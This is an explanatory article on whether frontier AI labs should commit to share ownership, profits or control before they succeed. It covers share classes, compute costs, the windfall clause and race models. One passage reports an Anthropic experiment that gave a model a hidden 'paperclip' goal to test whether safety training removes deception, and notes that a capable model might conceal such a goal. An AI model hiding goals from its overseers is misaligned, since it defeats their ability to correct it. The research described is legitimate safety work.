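# Whether frontier AI labs should share ownership and control before they succeed

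## Who owns the frontier labs, who controls them, and why they need outside money

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do little else. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX run labs inside much larger businesses, and Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China are smaller rivals. All of them now offer AI models to customers. Several also say they are working towards AI that could do most paid work, and the owners of such a system might collect a large share of the world's income.

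That prospect has led to proposals that the labs give away some of their ownership, or give outsiders a say in their decisions, before anyone knows which labs will succeed. The main objection is that a lab that has promised away part of its profits or votes has less to offer the next investor. Labs need investors' money to buy computing power, and their competitors raise tens of billions of dollars at a time. The strength of this objection depends on what a lab would give up and how much money it needs.

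### Shares, votes and legal forms

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually comes with economic rights, meaning a claim on the company's profits and on the price if someone buys the company, and with control rights, meaning the power to elect directors or approve major decisions such as a merger. In a simple company, someone with 30% of the shares has 30% of the votes and gets 30% of any dividend. But a company can also create share classes, each with its own votes and its own claim on profits, which can separate control rights from economic rights almost completely.

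Anthropic has five classes of shares, according to Financial Express's account of its prospectus. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, have no ordinary votes. Class E shares, for employees other than the founders, carry votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. The other two classes consist of one share each, with no economic rights. One gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and the other lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial interest, elect a majority of the board. The founders' share of the equity is much smaller than their share of the vote. They hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, counting certain options and proxies, which is roughly 9% of the company at the price of its stock market listing.

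Companies mostly raise money by creating new shares and selling them, which reduces the existing owners' percentages. This is called dilution. Suppose a founder holds 40 of a company's 100 shares, each worth $1 million, and the company sells 25 new shares to an investor for $25 million. There are now 125 shares, so the founder owns 32% of the company instead of 40%. The founder's stake is still worth $40 million (32% of $125 million), but it carries a smaller share of the votes and of whatever the company earns later. A few rounds of this can turn a majority owner into a minority one, so founders who care about control want special shares.

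A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend any money it earns on its stated purpose, so it can accept donations but cannot offer investors a return. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. PBC status does not determine who picks the directors, which depends on who holds the votes.

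An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. It can raise new money for the company and let earlier shareholders cash out. In Anthropic's IPO, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026. About 956 million of the shares were new, so the company received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Existing holders received the other $2 billion or so. The buyers got a little over 5% of the company, which was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

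### Seven labs compared

The percentages for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and are as of October 2025, when the company finished reorganising. Share sales since then have diluted every holder who did not buy in. SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026 (JawaPos, *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun*, 2026) and went public in June. The details below for Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, and for voting power in SpaceX, reflect what was generally known in 2025 and may have changed since.

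| Lab | Who owns it (economic rights) | Who controls it (control rights) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, current and former employees and other investors 47% (October 2025) | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all directors and can replace them |
| Anthropic | Founders (roughly 9%), employees, private investors, business partners and, since November 2026, stock market buyers | Founders hold 50.1% of general votes; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board |
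| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, owns all of it | Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX, a listed company since June 2026 | Elon Musk, who held a majority of SpaceX's votes before the listing |
| Meta's lab | Meta, a listed company, owns all of it | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of Meta's votes |
| Mistral | Founders, staff and private investors, among them the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML | Founders and investors, through the board of a private company |
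| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng and the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which he co-founded | Liang Wenfeng |

Broad ownership and narrow control already coexist at some frontier labs. Anyone with a brokerage account can own part of Google DeepMind by buying Alphabet shares, but those shares bring almost no influence over the lab. At OpenAI, a foundation with about a quarter of the equity appoints every director, while Microsoft, with slightly more equity, appoints none. In six of the seven labs, a group of eight people or fewer can choose most of the board or outvote the other shareholders.

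### What the computing costs

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and its founders pledged $1 billion to it in December 2015. According to Outlook Business, by 2019 it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, so it opened a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns.

Most of the expense is computing. Training a model takes many thousands of specialised chips before there is anything to sell. Running the finished model for customers takes more chips, but brings in revenue. In February 2026 OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training, according to internal documents described in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. OpenAI has since revised its plans, but if the proportions still hold, about two thirds of the spending is on models that are not yet earning anything.

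In September, the Financial Times reported newer projections from an OpenAI presentation. OpenAI expects revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, and plans to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The $278 billion shortfall has to be covered with money from outside the company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, including commitments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, but CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says it is projected to use up that money by 2028. In November it raised another $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after reportedly hoping for up to $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд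 на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Forecasts like these change so much that the $278 billion is reliable only as an order of magnitude. In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It raised that forecast to $17 billion later that year and to $25 billion in early 2026. By 1 December the figure was $45 billion, according to unnamed sources in a report from The Information that CNA summarised in *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The forecast for 2027 fell from $57 billion in February to $40 billion, but the newer figure depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion.

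Anthropic's figures are larger and easier to misread. Its filing of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to the end of September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and MarketWatch had estimated up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that these two totals were calculated differently, since MarketWatch combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen. The $900.9 billion covers the longest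 period.

Anthropic has so far covered most of its computing costs with revenue from customers rather than money from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. But third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, which is slightly less than the spending commitments due in the next twelve months, even before salaries. Those commitments average about $106 billion a year through 2030. Revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, and Anthropic can manage the commitments if anything like that growth continues. If growth stops, it will need its cash reserves and possibly a good deal more money.

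Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the need for outside money at a conference in December 2025. He said a lab has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to a competitor, and if it orders too much, its revenue may not cover the contracts. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic case, near the 10th percentile of its growth scenarios. On this account, outside money serves less to cover losses than to provide a reserve that makes suppliers willing to sign contracts.

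Some of that money comes from suppliers. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) to the chip company Broadcom to cover lease payments. According to UA.News's *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, the notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert at 85% of the market price. Broadcom would then get about $1.18 of shares for each dollar owed, and the cost would fall on other shareholders, whose stakes would be diluted when business was already going badly.

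Donations are far smaller than these sums. At $45 billion a year, OpenAI spends about $123 million a day more than it takes in. The Gates Foundation gave away nearly $8.5 billion in 2025, which would cover ten weeks of that shortfall. MacKenzie Scott's giving over five years, more than $19 billion, would cover five months. Even a large research grant of $5 million would cover only about an hour. Warren Buffett is leaving Berkshire Hathaway shares worth $163 billion to four family foundations. *Γουόρεν Μπάφετ* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, projects that this will fund at least $8 billion a year in spending from 2035. The whole fortune is less than a fifth of Anthropic's commitments.

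Even the OpenAI Foundation would need investors' money to pay for OpenAI's computing. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but they consist of OpenAI shares and rights to more of them, which the foundation would have to sell to raise the money. Its grants in 2025 came to $41 million.

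These spending plans may exceed what advanced AI has to cost, because each lab orders capacity partly in response to the others. But a single lab deciding alone still has to pay its bills, and it still depends on people who expect a return.

### What success would mean, and what a lab could share

People in this debate use "succeed" in two senses. One is commercial dominance, where a lab takes most of a very large market and keeps earning high profits from it. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that Anthropic already receives 55% of what companies spend on access to language models through APIs. The other sense is technical, building AI that can do most human work, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A lab could dominate the market for coding tools without coming close to AGI. It could also build AGI and make little from it, if rivals copied the system within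 months and competition pushed prices down. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's plan ties the two together, because its business depends on using AI to build better AI and it says it will lose to its competitors otherwise.

A lab could share its proceeds or its power to make decisions. It can share proceeds by giving away shares, promising part of its future profits or paying into a fund. Sharing decisions means giving others power over what the lab builds, when it releases it and who may use it. A person could receive a cheque from an AI company every year and have no means of stopping it from doing something reckless, while a trustee could have that power without owning shares or receiving any money. The proceeds are most of what is at stake if success is commercial, but if AI can do most human work, the decisions could matter more than the money, even for people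 who receive some of it.

Five positions differ on what labs should share and when. Supporters of early commitment want labs to bind themselves now, for instance with a windfall clause, which is a promise to give away a rising share of profits if profits become extremely large. Their most direct opponents want labs to raise capital first, on whatever terms investors like best, and share once they succeed. Another group wants to sell shares to as many people as possible, so that ordinary savers own the gains and take the risks. Advocates of a public stake want the state to set up a wealth fund that holds company shares for citizens and pays the returns to them or to the state. Others care mainly about control, and would give employees, the public or governments a part in labs' decisions, whoever ends up with the money.

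## The case for committing to share before success

Supporters of early commitment argue that a promise to share costs shareholders little while their lab has only a small chance of earning trillions of dollars, because they will probably never have to pay. Nobody knows yet which lab will win, so each lab might have to pay but might also benefit from another lab's promise. The people who would resist such a promise also have less money at stake. After a lab succeeds, the promise costs trillions, the winner knows that it will be the one paying, and everyone else has little to offer it in return.

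AI labs have more reason to commit to sharing before they know which of them will win, and insurance works in a similar way. Neighbours may agree to help rebuild any house that burns down, but only while none of them knows whose it will be. After the fire, the owners of the undamaged houses have no selfish reason to join. The analogy is imperfect because a fund that spread the winner's money across the world would return very little to the losing labs. Those labs would benefit mainly if the promise made the race less reckless.

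Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that by the time large-scale redistribution becomes necessary, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid taxes, and citizens may have too little leverage to make them pay. Governments now depend on taxing people's work, and companies depend on their labor. If AI did most of the work, both would have less need to compromise with the public.

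Huang works at Anthropic and Manning at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They think their argument also counts against promises to pay later, because the winner would have to hand over the money when nobody could force it to. They would rather spread ownership of AI, access to computing power and training before advanced AI arrives. A lab can therefore commit early either by signing a promise or by handing something over. Signing is cheap because the lab will probably never pay, whereas giving away shares today has a certain cost.

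### What the promise costs as success gets closer

Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of making a $10 trillion profit and promises to give away half of it. The expected cost of the promise is the $5 trillion it would give away multiplied by the 1% chance of having to do so, or $50 billion.

| Chance of the $10 trillion profit | Expected cost of promising half |
|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion |
| 5% | $250 billion |
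| 20% | $1 trillion |
| 50% | $2.5 trillion |
| Certain | $5 trillion |

If the chance is 1%, the promise would cost about 3% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at listing, or 4% of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion. At 20%, it would cost two thirds of Anthropic's value or 80% of OpenAI's, and shareholders would be very unlikely to accept that.

But this comparison makes early promises look cheaper than they are, because a lab's chance of success also affects what its shares are worth. The $10 trillion adds $100 billion to the lab's expected value at a 1% chance of success and $2 trillion at 20%. The promise takes half of that amount in both cases, so someone who invests only for the chance of an enormous success loses half of what they are paying for. The promise takes a small percentage of the lab's value only if most of that value comes from more ordinary outcomes.

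That could still be true of a lab worth over a trillion dollars. A company priced at 20 times its annual profit needs to earn $75 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion, and a few technology companies already earn more than that. If Anthropic's shareholders are hoping for profits on that scale, a promise that starts to matter only at a trillion dollars a year takes little from them. It could take a lot if they are paying for a chance to own AI that does most human work.

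### How the windfall clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (2020) is the most detailed proposal for such a promise. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues wrote it while working at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and OpenAI was among their funders. Under their proposal, a company signs a contract to donate a share of its annual pre-tax profits. The share rises as those profits grow relative to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. They chose a relative measure because a profit that looks enormous today might be unremarkable in a much larger economy.

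Their illustrative schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $120 trillion, a round number close to today's.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Rate owed on profit in this bracket | Bracket in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
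| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $12 trillion |

The 1% rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity. It is mainly meant to get the company into the habit of paying and to leave evidence that the company meant the contract to be binding. On 2018 profits, Saudi Aramco was the only company in the world above the first bracket. Apple's pre-tax profits have since grown to more than $130 billion a year, which would put it slightly above that bracket too. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket.

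Their example is a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. Shared equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each for the year.

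This is far less than half, and the amount depends heavily on how quickly the profits arrive. With world output at $120 trillion, a lab that made $10 trillion in one year would owe about $1.77 trillion. If it made the same total over ten years, at $1 trillion a year, it would owe $8.8 billion a year, or $88 billion in all. That is less than 1% of its profit, about the same proportion as an ordinary large company gives away now, even though the lab could be the most profitable company in history throughout that decade.

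O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated what signing would have cost in 2019. They assumed a 1% chance that the company would owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060, and they reduced future payments by 10% for each year of delay. The expected cost came to $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The 1% chance divides the cost by 100, and the 41-year wait divides it by about another 75. With a 20% chance and payments starting in ten years, the same formula gives about $340 billion, more than 500 times as much.

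### Whether directors may sign it, and who gets the money

Company directors can give away shareholders' money only within limits. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they may donate to charity if they reasonably believe the gift benefits the company, for instance through its reputation, and courts rarely second-guess them. But gifts must be reasonable in size, and Delaware judges have used the federal limit on tax deductions, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A large windfall payment could exceed that.

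O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare it to granting share options. In 2005 Facebook, which had been worth about $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. The grant would look absurd if judged by the result, but it was reasonable at the time. Shareholders would have three years from the signing to sue, so a lawsuit that began after the windfall would probably come too late.

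This defence gets weaker as success gets closer, and the authors accept that signing might breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. So labs have a legal reason to sign early as well as a financial one. The analysis is about ordinary companies, though. Directors of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic may be freer to defend a large gift as part of the company's stated purpose.

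The proposal is much less definite about who would receive the money. It outlines three options: a fund whose expert managers make grants wherever they do the most good, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a group of teams that use AI to work on the United Nations' development goals. O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to cross borders, which is one reason they prefer the clause to a national tax on profits that would mostly benefit the winning lab's country. They also think a few companies would be easier to persuade than a political majority, although they would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

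### Whether competing labs would want to sign

A company might sign a commitment to share to attract employees, improve its reputation or make governments less likely to seize its profits. The Belgian mining company Union Minière, for example, made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it began to worry about nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Congo a cheque for social welfare, but the governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite this as a precedent for sharing a windfall, but Union Minière made the offer after it had succeeded, because it still feared nationalisation.

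Committing to share may have a more direct benefit if a race between labs is dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing mathematical model of an AI race. Each firm chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster that ruins everyone. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The other important number is the firms' "enmity", which is 0 if losing to a rival is as good as winning and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster.

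When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A firm that is only slightly ahead takes large risks to stay ahead.

Now suppose that all the firms promise half of the prize to charity, and that a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to them. Winning and losing become more alike, because half the prize goes to charity whoever wins. In the model, this lowers enmity to about 0.28 and raises the winner's safety to 0.72. The prize is worth only 90% as much to the winner as before, but the winner has a 72% chance of enjoying it instead of 40%. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 of the original prize.

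Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain from signing before they know who is ahead, and that they gain more when the race is more dangerous. They also find that firms are often willing to sign after they know. The leader in the example above would want to reduce a pledge of the whole prize to about 65%, which is enough to make the race fully safe, but would still prefer the full pledge to none. This partly contradicts the claim that labs must commit before a leader emerges. However, even the firms that sign late in this model do so before the race is over, when the promise can still prevent a disaster. Once the winner has its prize, it gains nothing by paying.

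The result also depends on how much firms care about the charity. If an investor wants only a financial return, a donated dollar is worth nothing to them, so the model predicts no drop in enmity. The race stays just as dangerous, and the investor loses the donated share. The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only after every competitor has signed and that they trust each other to pay. It is a good argument for a joint promise between labs whose owners are at least partly altruistic, but a much weaker one for a promise by a single lab that has to raise money from ordinary funds.

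O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that investors might prefer labs that have not signed. They suggest letting a lab sell new shares whose claim on windfall profits comes before the charity's. That would protect new investors, but a lab that raised money this way every year would keep adding claims that come before the charity's.

### How a lab could avoid paying

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would have good reason to try to avoid paying. It might move profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would make the contract cover the parent company and everything it owns worldwide. It might try to pay the profits to shareholders first, but companies may pay dividends only from what is left after their liabilities. It might sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit, and selling for less than the AI was worth would hurt its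 own shareholders.

It is harder to prevent a lab from spending its money before it becomes profit. OpenAI expects its costs to exceed its revenue through 2030, and until then it would owe nothing under the schedule, however dominant it became. A lab could keep reinvesting everything it earned in new data centres while its shareholders grew rich from a rising share price. The authors suggest basing the payments on the company's market value instead, which managers cannot easily push down without angering shareholders. But then a lab might owe money in a year when it made no profit, and it would have to sell shares to pay.

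The company could also break the contract. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, John Bridge, then a law student, argues that under English law this would often be cheaper. If a lab owed $488 billion and had a 50% chance of losing in court, refusing to pay would cost it $244 billion on average, plus legal fees. Courts also tend to ignore losses they consider too speculative. A charity that sued before the windfall arrived would have to persuade a judge that the lab was about to earn more than 1% of the world's output, probably using evidence that only the lab had. If the lab had already sold its technology to an honest buyer, the court would not force it to undo the sale.

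Bridge suggests asking a panel of experts to value the loss, though a lab would probably insist on including some AI sceptics. He also recommends promising shares instead of cash. Courts usually award damages when a company breaks a promise to pay money, but they are more willing to order it to hand over something the other side cannot buy elsewhere, such as a special class of its shares.

Moving abroad would not cancel the contract, and O'Keefe and colleagues recommend choosing courts with a wide reach. They also suggest that the company pay the charity's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would help in a lawsuit. But they admit that a company this rich might bribe or threaten the people who enforce the law, and that no contract can fully prevent this. Huang and Manning have the same worry about redistribution in general. Signing early helps somewhat, because the winner would have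 to break a promise rather than refuse a request, but somebody still has to be strong enough to enforce the promise.

### Control, and people harmed before the windfall

Even a lab that paid in full would keep control of its AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and leave control for later work. Any shares the lab gave the charity would carry no votes. This lack of control is a serious gap if AI can do most human work, since the recipients would depend on the owner's continued willingness to pay.

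The clause might even concentrate power further. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies and could make the race worse. Ordinary profits belong to shareholders, but managers might influence where donations go, and the original proposal suggests giving companies some say in the spending to persuade them to sign. A chief executive who could direct hundreds of billions of dollars a year to favoured causes would have a strong incentive to win. An independent distributor would reduce this risk but would make the clause less attractive to the people who have to agree to it.

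The high thresholds also mean that the clause wouldn't help people whom AI harms earlier. Several labs could put millions of people out of work while each earned $100 billion a year, and none of them would owe anything. Huang and Manning think that ordinary welfare systems might fail if even 15% of people lost their jobs or saw their wages fall while more of the economy's income went to the owners of AI. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the clause for one unlikely scenario and that other policies should deal with the rest. That is reasonable, but the high thresholds also make the clause cheap enough for labs to sign, and a version that helped people sooner would cost them more today.

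### Whether any lab has signed

No frontier lab is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. Bridge described it as something lawyers still had to draft, and he shelved his project in 2023. OpenAI's capped-profit structure had a similar purpose, and Anthropic has a Public Benefit Fund and giving pledges from its founders. None of these is a contract to donate a share of profits that rises as profits grow relative to world output.

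In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign a commitment to share a windfall as their prospects improved. They also pointed out that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it is not close to a windfall. The promise is still cheap for a new lab with little chance of winning, but that lab is unlikely ever to owe anything. The leading labs' signatures would matter most, and signing would now cost them far more than in 2020.

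## The case for raising capital first and sharing later

Supporters of raising capital first argue that a lab can share only what it earns, and that it will earn little if it cannot pay for computing power. They want labs to sell ordinary shares now, with no limit on investors' returns and no prior claim on profits, and to share those profits once there are some. They also think a successful lab can contribute more than money, by studying the most capable models, influencing its competitors and advising governments, and that a lab that has fallen behind can do much less of this.

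OpenAI made this argument in December 2024, when it proposed to end its cap on investors' returns. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) said it had raised $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit, but estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Some investors had already made their funding conditional on such a change. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, about twelve times its 2019 estimate of the total it would need.

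A promise to share ownership and control is easiest to make at the beginning, but that is also when a lab knows least about how much money it will need. Limits that investors accept in a $10 billion project may put them off one that costs hundreds of billions.

### Why a lab cannot easily wait

Like Amodei, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, stresses in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that labs must plan their computing years ahead. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceX contracts should cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or $37 billion a year. That is more than half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and it goes to the owner of a competing lab. If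 a lab cannot convince suppliers that it will pay, others may take the capacity it will need in a few years.

Revenue also depends heavily on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's sales in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A lab that missed one generation of models could lose many of its customers while it still owed money for computing, leaving it less to spend on the next generation. Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that the lead might not last, since Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion.

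Labs pay their employees partly in shares, so a promise to share profits also lowers the value of that pay. *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*, in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI announced an employee share sale in 2026 at $687.69 a share. At that price, an employee who sold 10,000 shares would receive almost $6.9 million. If OpenAI promised away 10% of its expected value, it would have to give employees about 11% more shares to offer the same pay, or risk losing them to a lab that had made no such promise.

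But a promise might also attract employees. Anthropic's founders tell prospective shareholders that the company's commitment to its mission gives it a competitive advantage in recruiting talented people, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article on the Greek business site Newmoney. They also ask buyers not to treat the shares as an ordinary investment. If they are right about recruitment, giving something away costs a lab less than the share price alone suggests.

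### Why influence might require staying at the frontier

Some safety research requires very capable models. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an Anthropic project to build a version of Claude with the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, suggested that training might remove naive deception because it is inefficient. A more sophisticated model might hide its goal successfully, and researchers with only weak models cannot test this.

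Anthropic makes a similar claim in its prospectus, saying it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls this a paradox, because more powerful AI is more likely to do something unexpected or dangerous. Access to a powerful model helps with safety only if researchers learn enough to make up for the added danger.

Other companies can copy a leading lab's safety rules, both when it tightens them and when it relaxes them. The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that many companies modelled their rules on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require. In 2026 Anthropic weakened some of its commitments. Kaplan told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company reasoned that if it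 paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would take the lead. The Centre for the Governance of AI largely agreed, but worried about the example Anthropic was setting.

Influence is useful only if the lab is willing to use it when doing so is expensive. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Anthropic said about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. This is a poor measure of total effort, because some safety work needs many people and little computing. But most of the research computing that investors pay for evidently goes to other work. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School objects that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

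It is also unclear how far Anthropic would slow down on its own. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing the company to let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but to slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and not to give in to business pressure. He said Anthropic's stronger finances strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times. If that is true, the company should be more willing to delay a valuable model now than it was before the IPO.

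### A smaller percentage of a larger company

A smaller share of a company can be worth more if raising capital makes the company large enough. Half of a $100 billion company is worth $50 billion, while 5% of a $2 trillion company is worth $100 billion. OpenAI used this reasoning to defend its 2025 reorganisation, announcing that its nonprofit's new stake would exceed $100 billion and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company.

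However, a lab's growth supports the case for sharing later only if it results from the terms on which the lab raised money. To give away as much value, a lab that gives away 10% instead of 50% has to become five times as valuable as it would have been with the more generous promise.

The result also depends on how successful the lab becomes. Suppose investors and employees could receive at most $500 billion in total, with everything above that going to a nonprofit. The table compares this hypothetical cap with the 26% stake that OpenAI's foundation held in October 2025, ignoring the foundation's rights to more shares.

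| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with ordinary shares if the company is only moderately successful, but much worse if the company reaches $10 trillion. Supporters of ordinary shares reply that a capped company would never get that far. But for the 26% to be worth more on average, ordinary terms would have to make the $10 trillion outcome about 3.7 times as likely, for instance by raising its chance from 5% to more than 18%. This is possible if investors refuse to fund capped companies at all, but unlikely if they only ask for a somewhat lower price.

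### Cheap use instead of dividends

A lab that never pays the public anything could still benefit it by selling AI cheaply. On 8 June 2026, as OpenAI announced that it had filed for an IPO, its chief executive and chief scientist published *Built for broad benefit*, a plan for the company's next phase (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They compare AI to electricity, which changed people's lives mainly through what they could do with it. They want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and an opportunity for "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates".

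OpenAI already gives a lot away in this sense. In December 2024, more than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them for free. Friar wrote that the company's models had more than a billion active users by July 2026. OpenAI had just cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, to 20 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends. Friar expects lower prices to bring in more customers, whose payments help fund better models.

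Economists have found that users usually receive most of the gains from new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. He estimated that innovators at first captured about 7% of the value they created, and that their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. If an invention saved society $100 a year, its inventor would receive $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth.

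An early estimate for AI suggests the same. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* that generative AI gave American consumers $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. They based this on how much money people would want to give up the tools for a month. The main providers' revenue from these products was about $7 billion. People may not know what they would accept, and the estimate leaves out anyone whose work AI made less valuable.

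Users could gain a lot from AI even if the labs' present valuations are right. At their latest share sale and IPO prices, OpenAI and Anthropic were worth $2.75 trillion together. If that were 2.2% of the total gain from their work, the total would be $125 trillion, or about one year of world output. AI could produce this by permanently raising output by about 5%, with future gains discounted at 5% a year. The total would have to be larger because other labs and chipmakers will want a share too, but a gain on this scale is not absurd.

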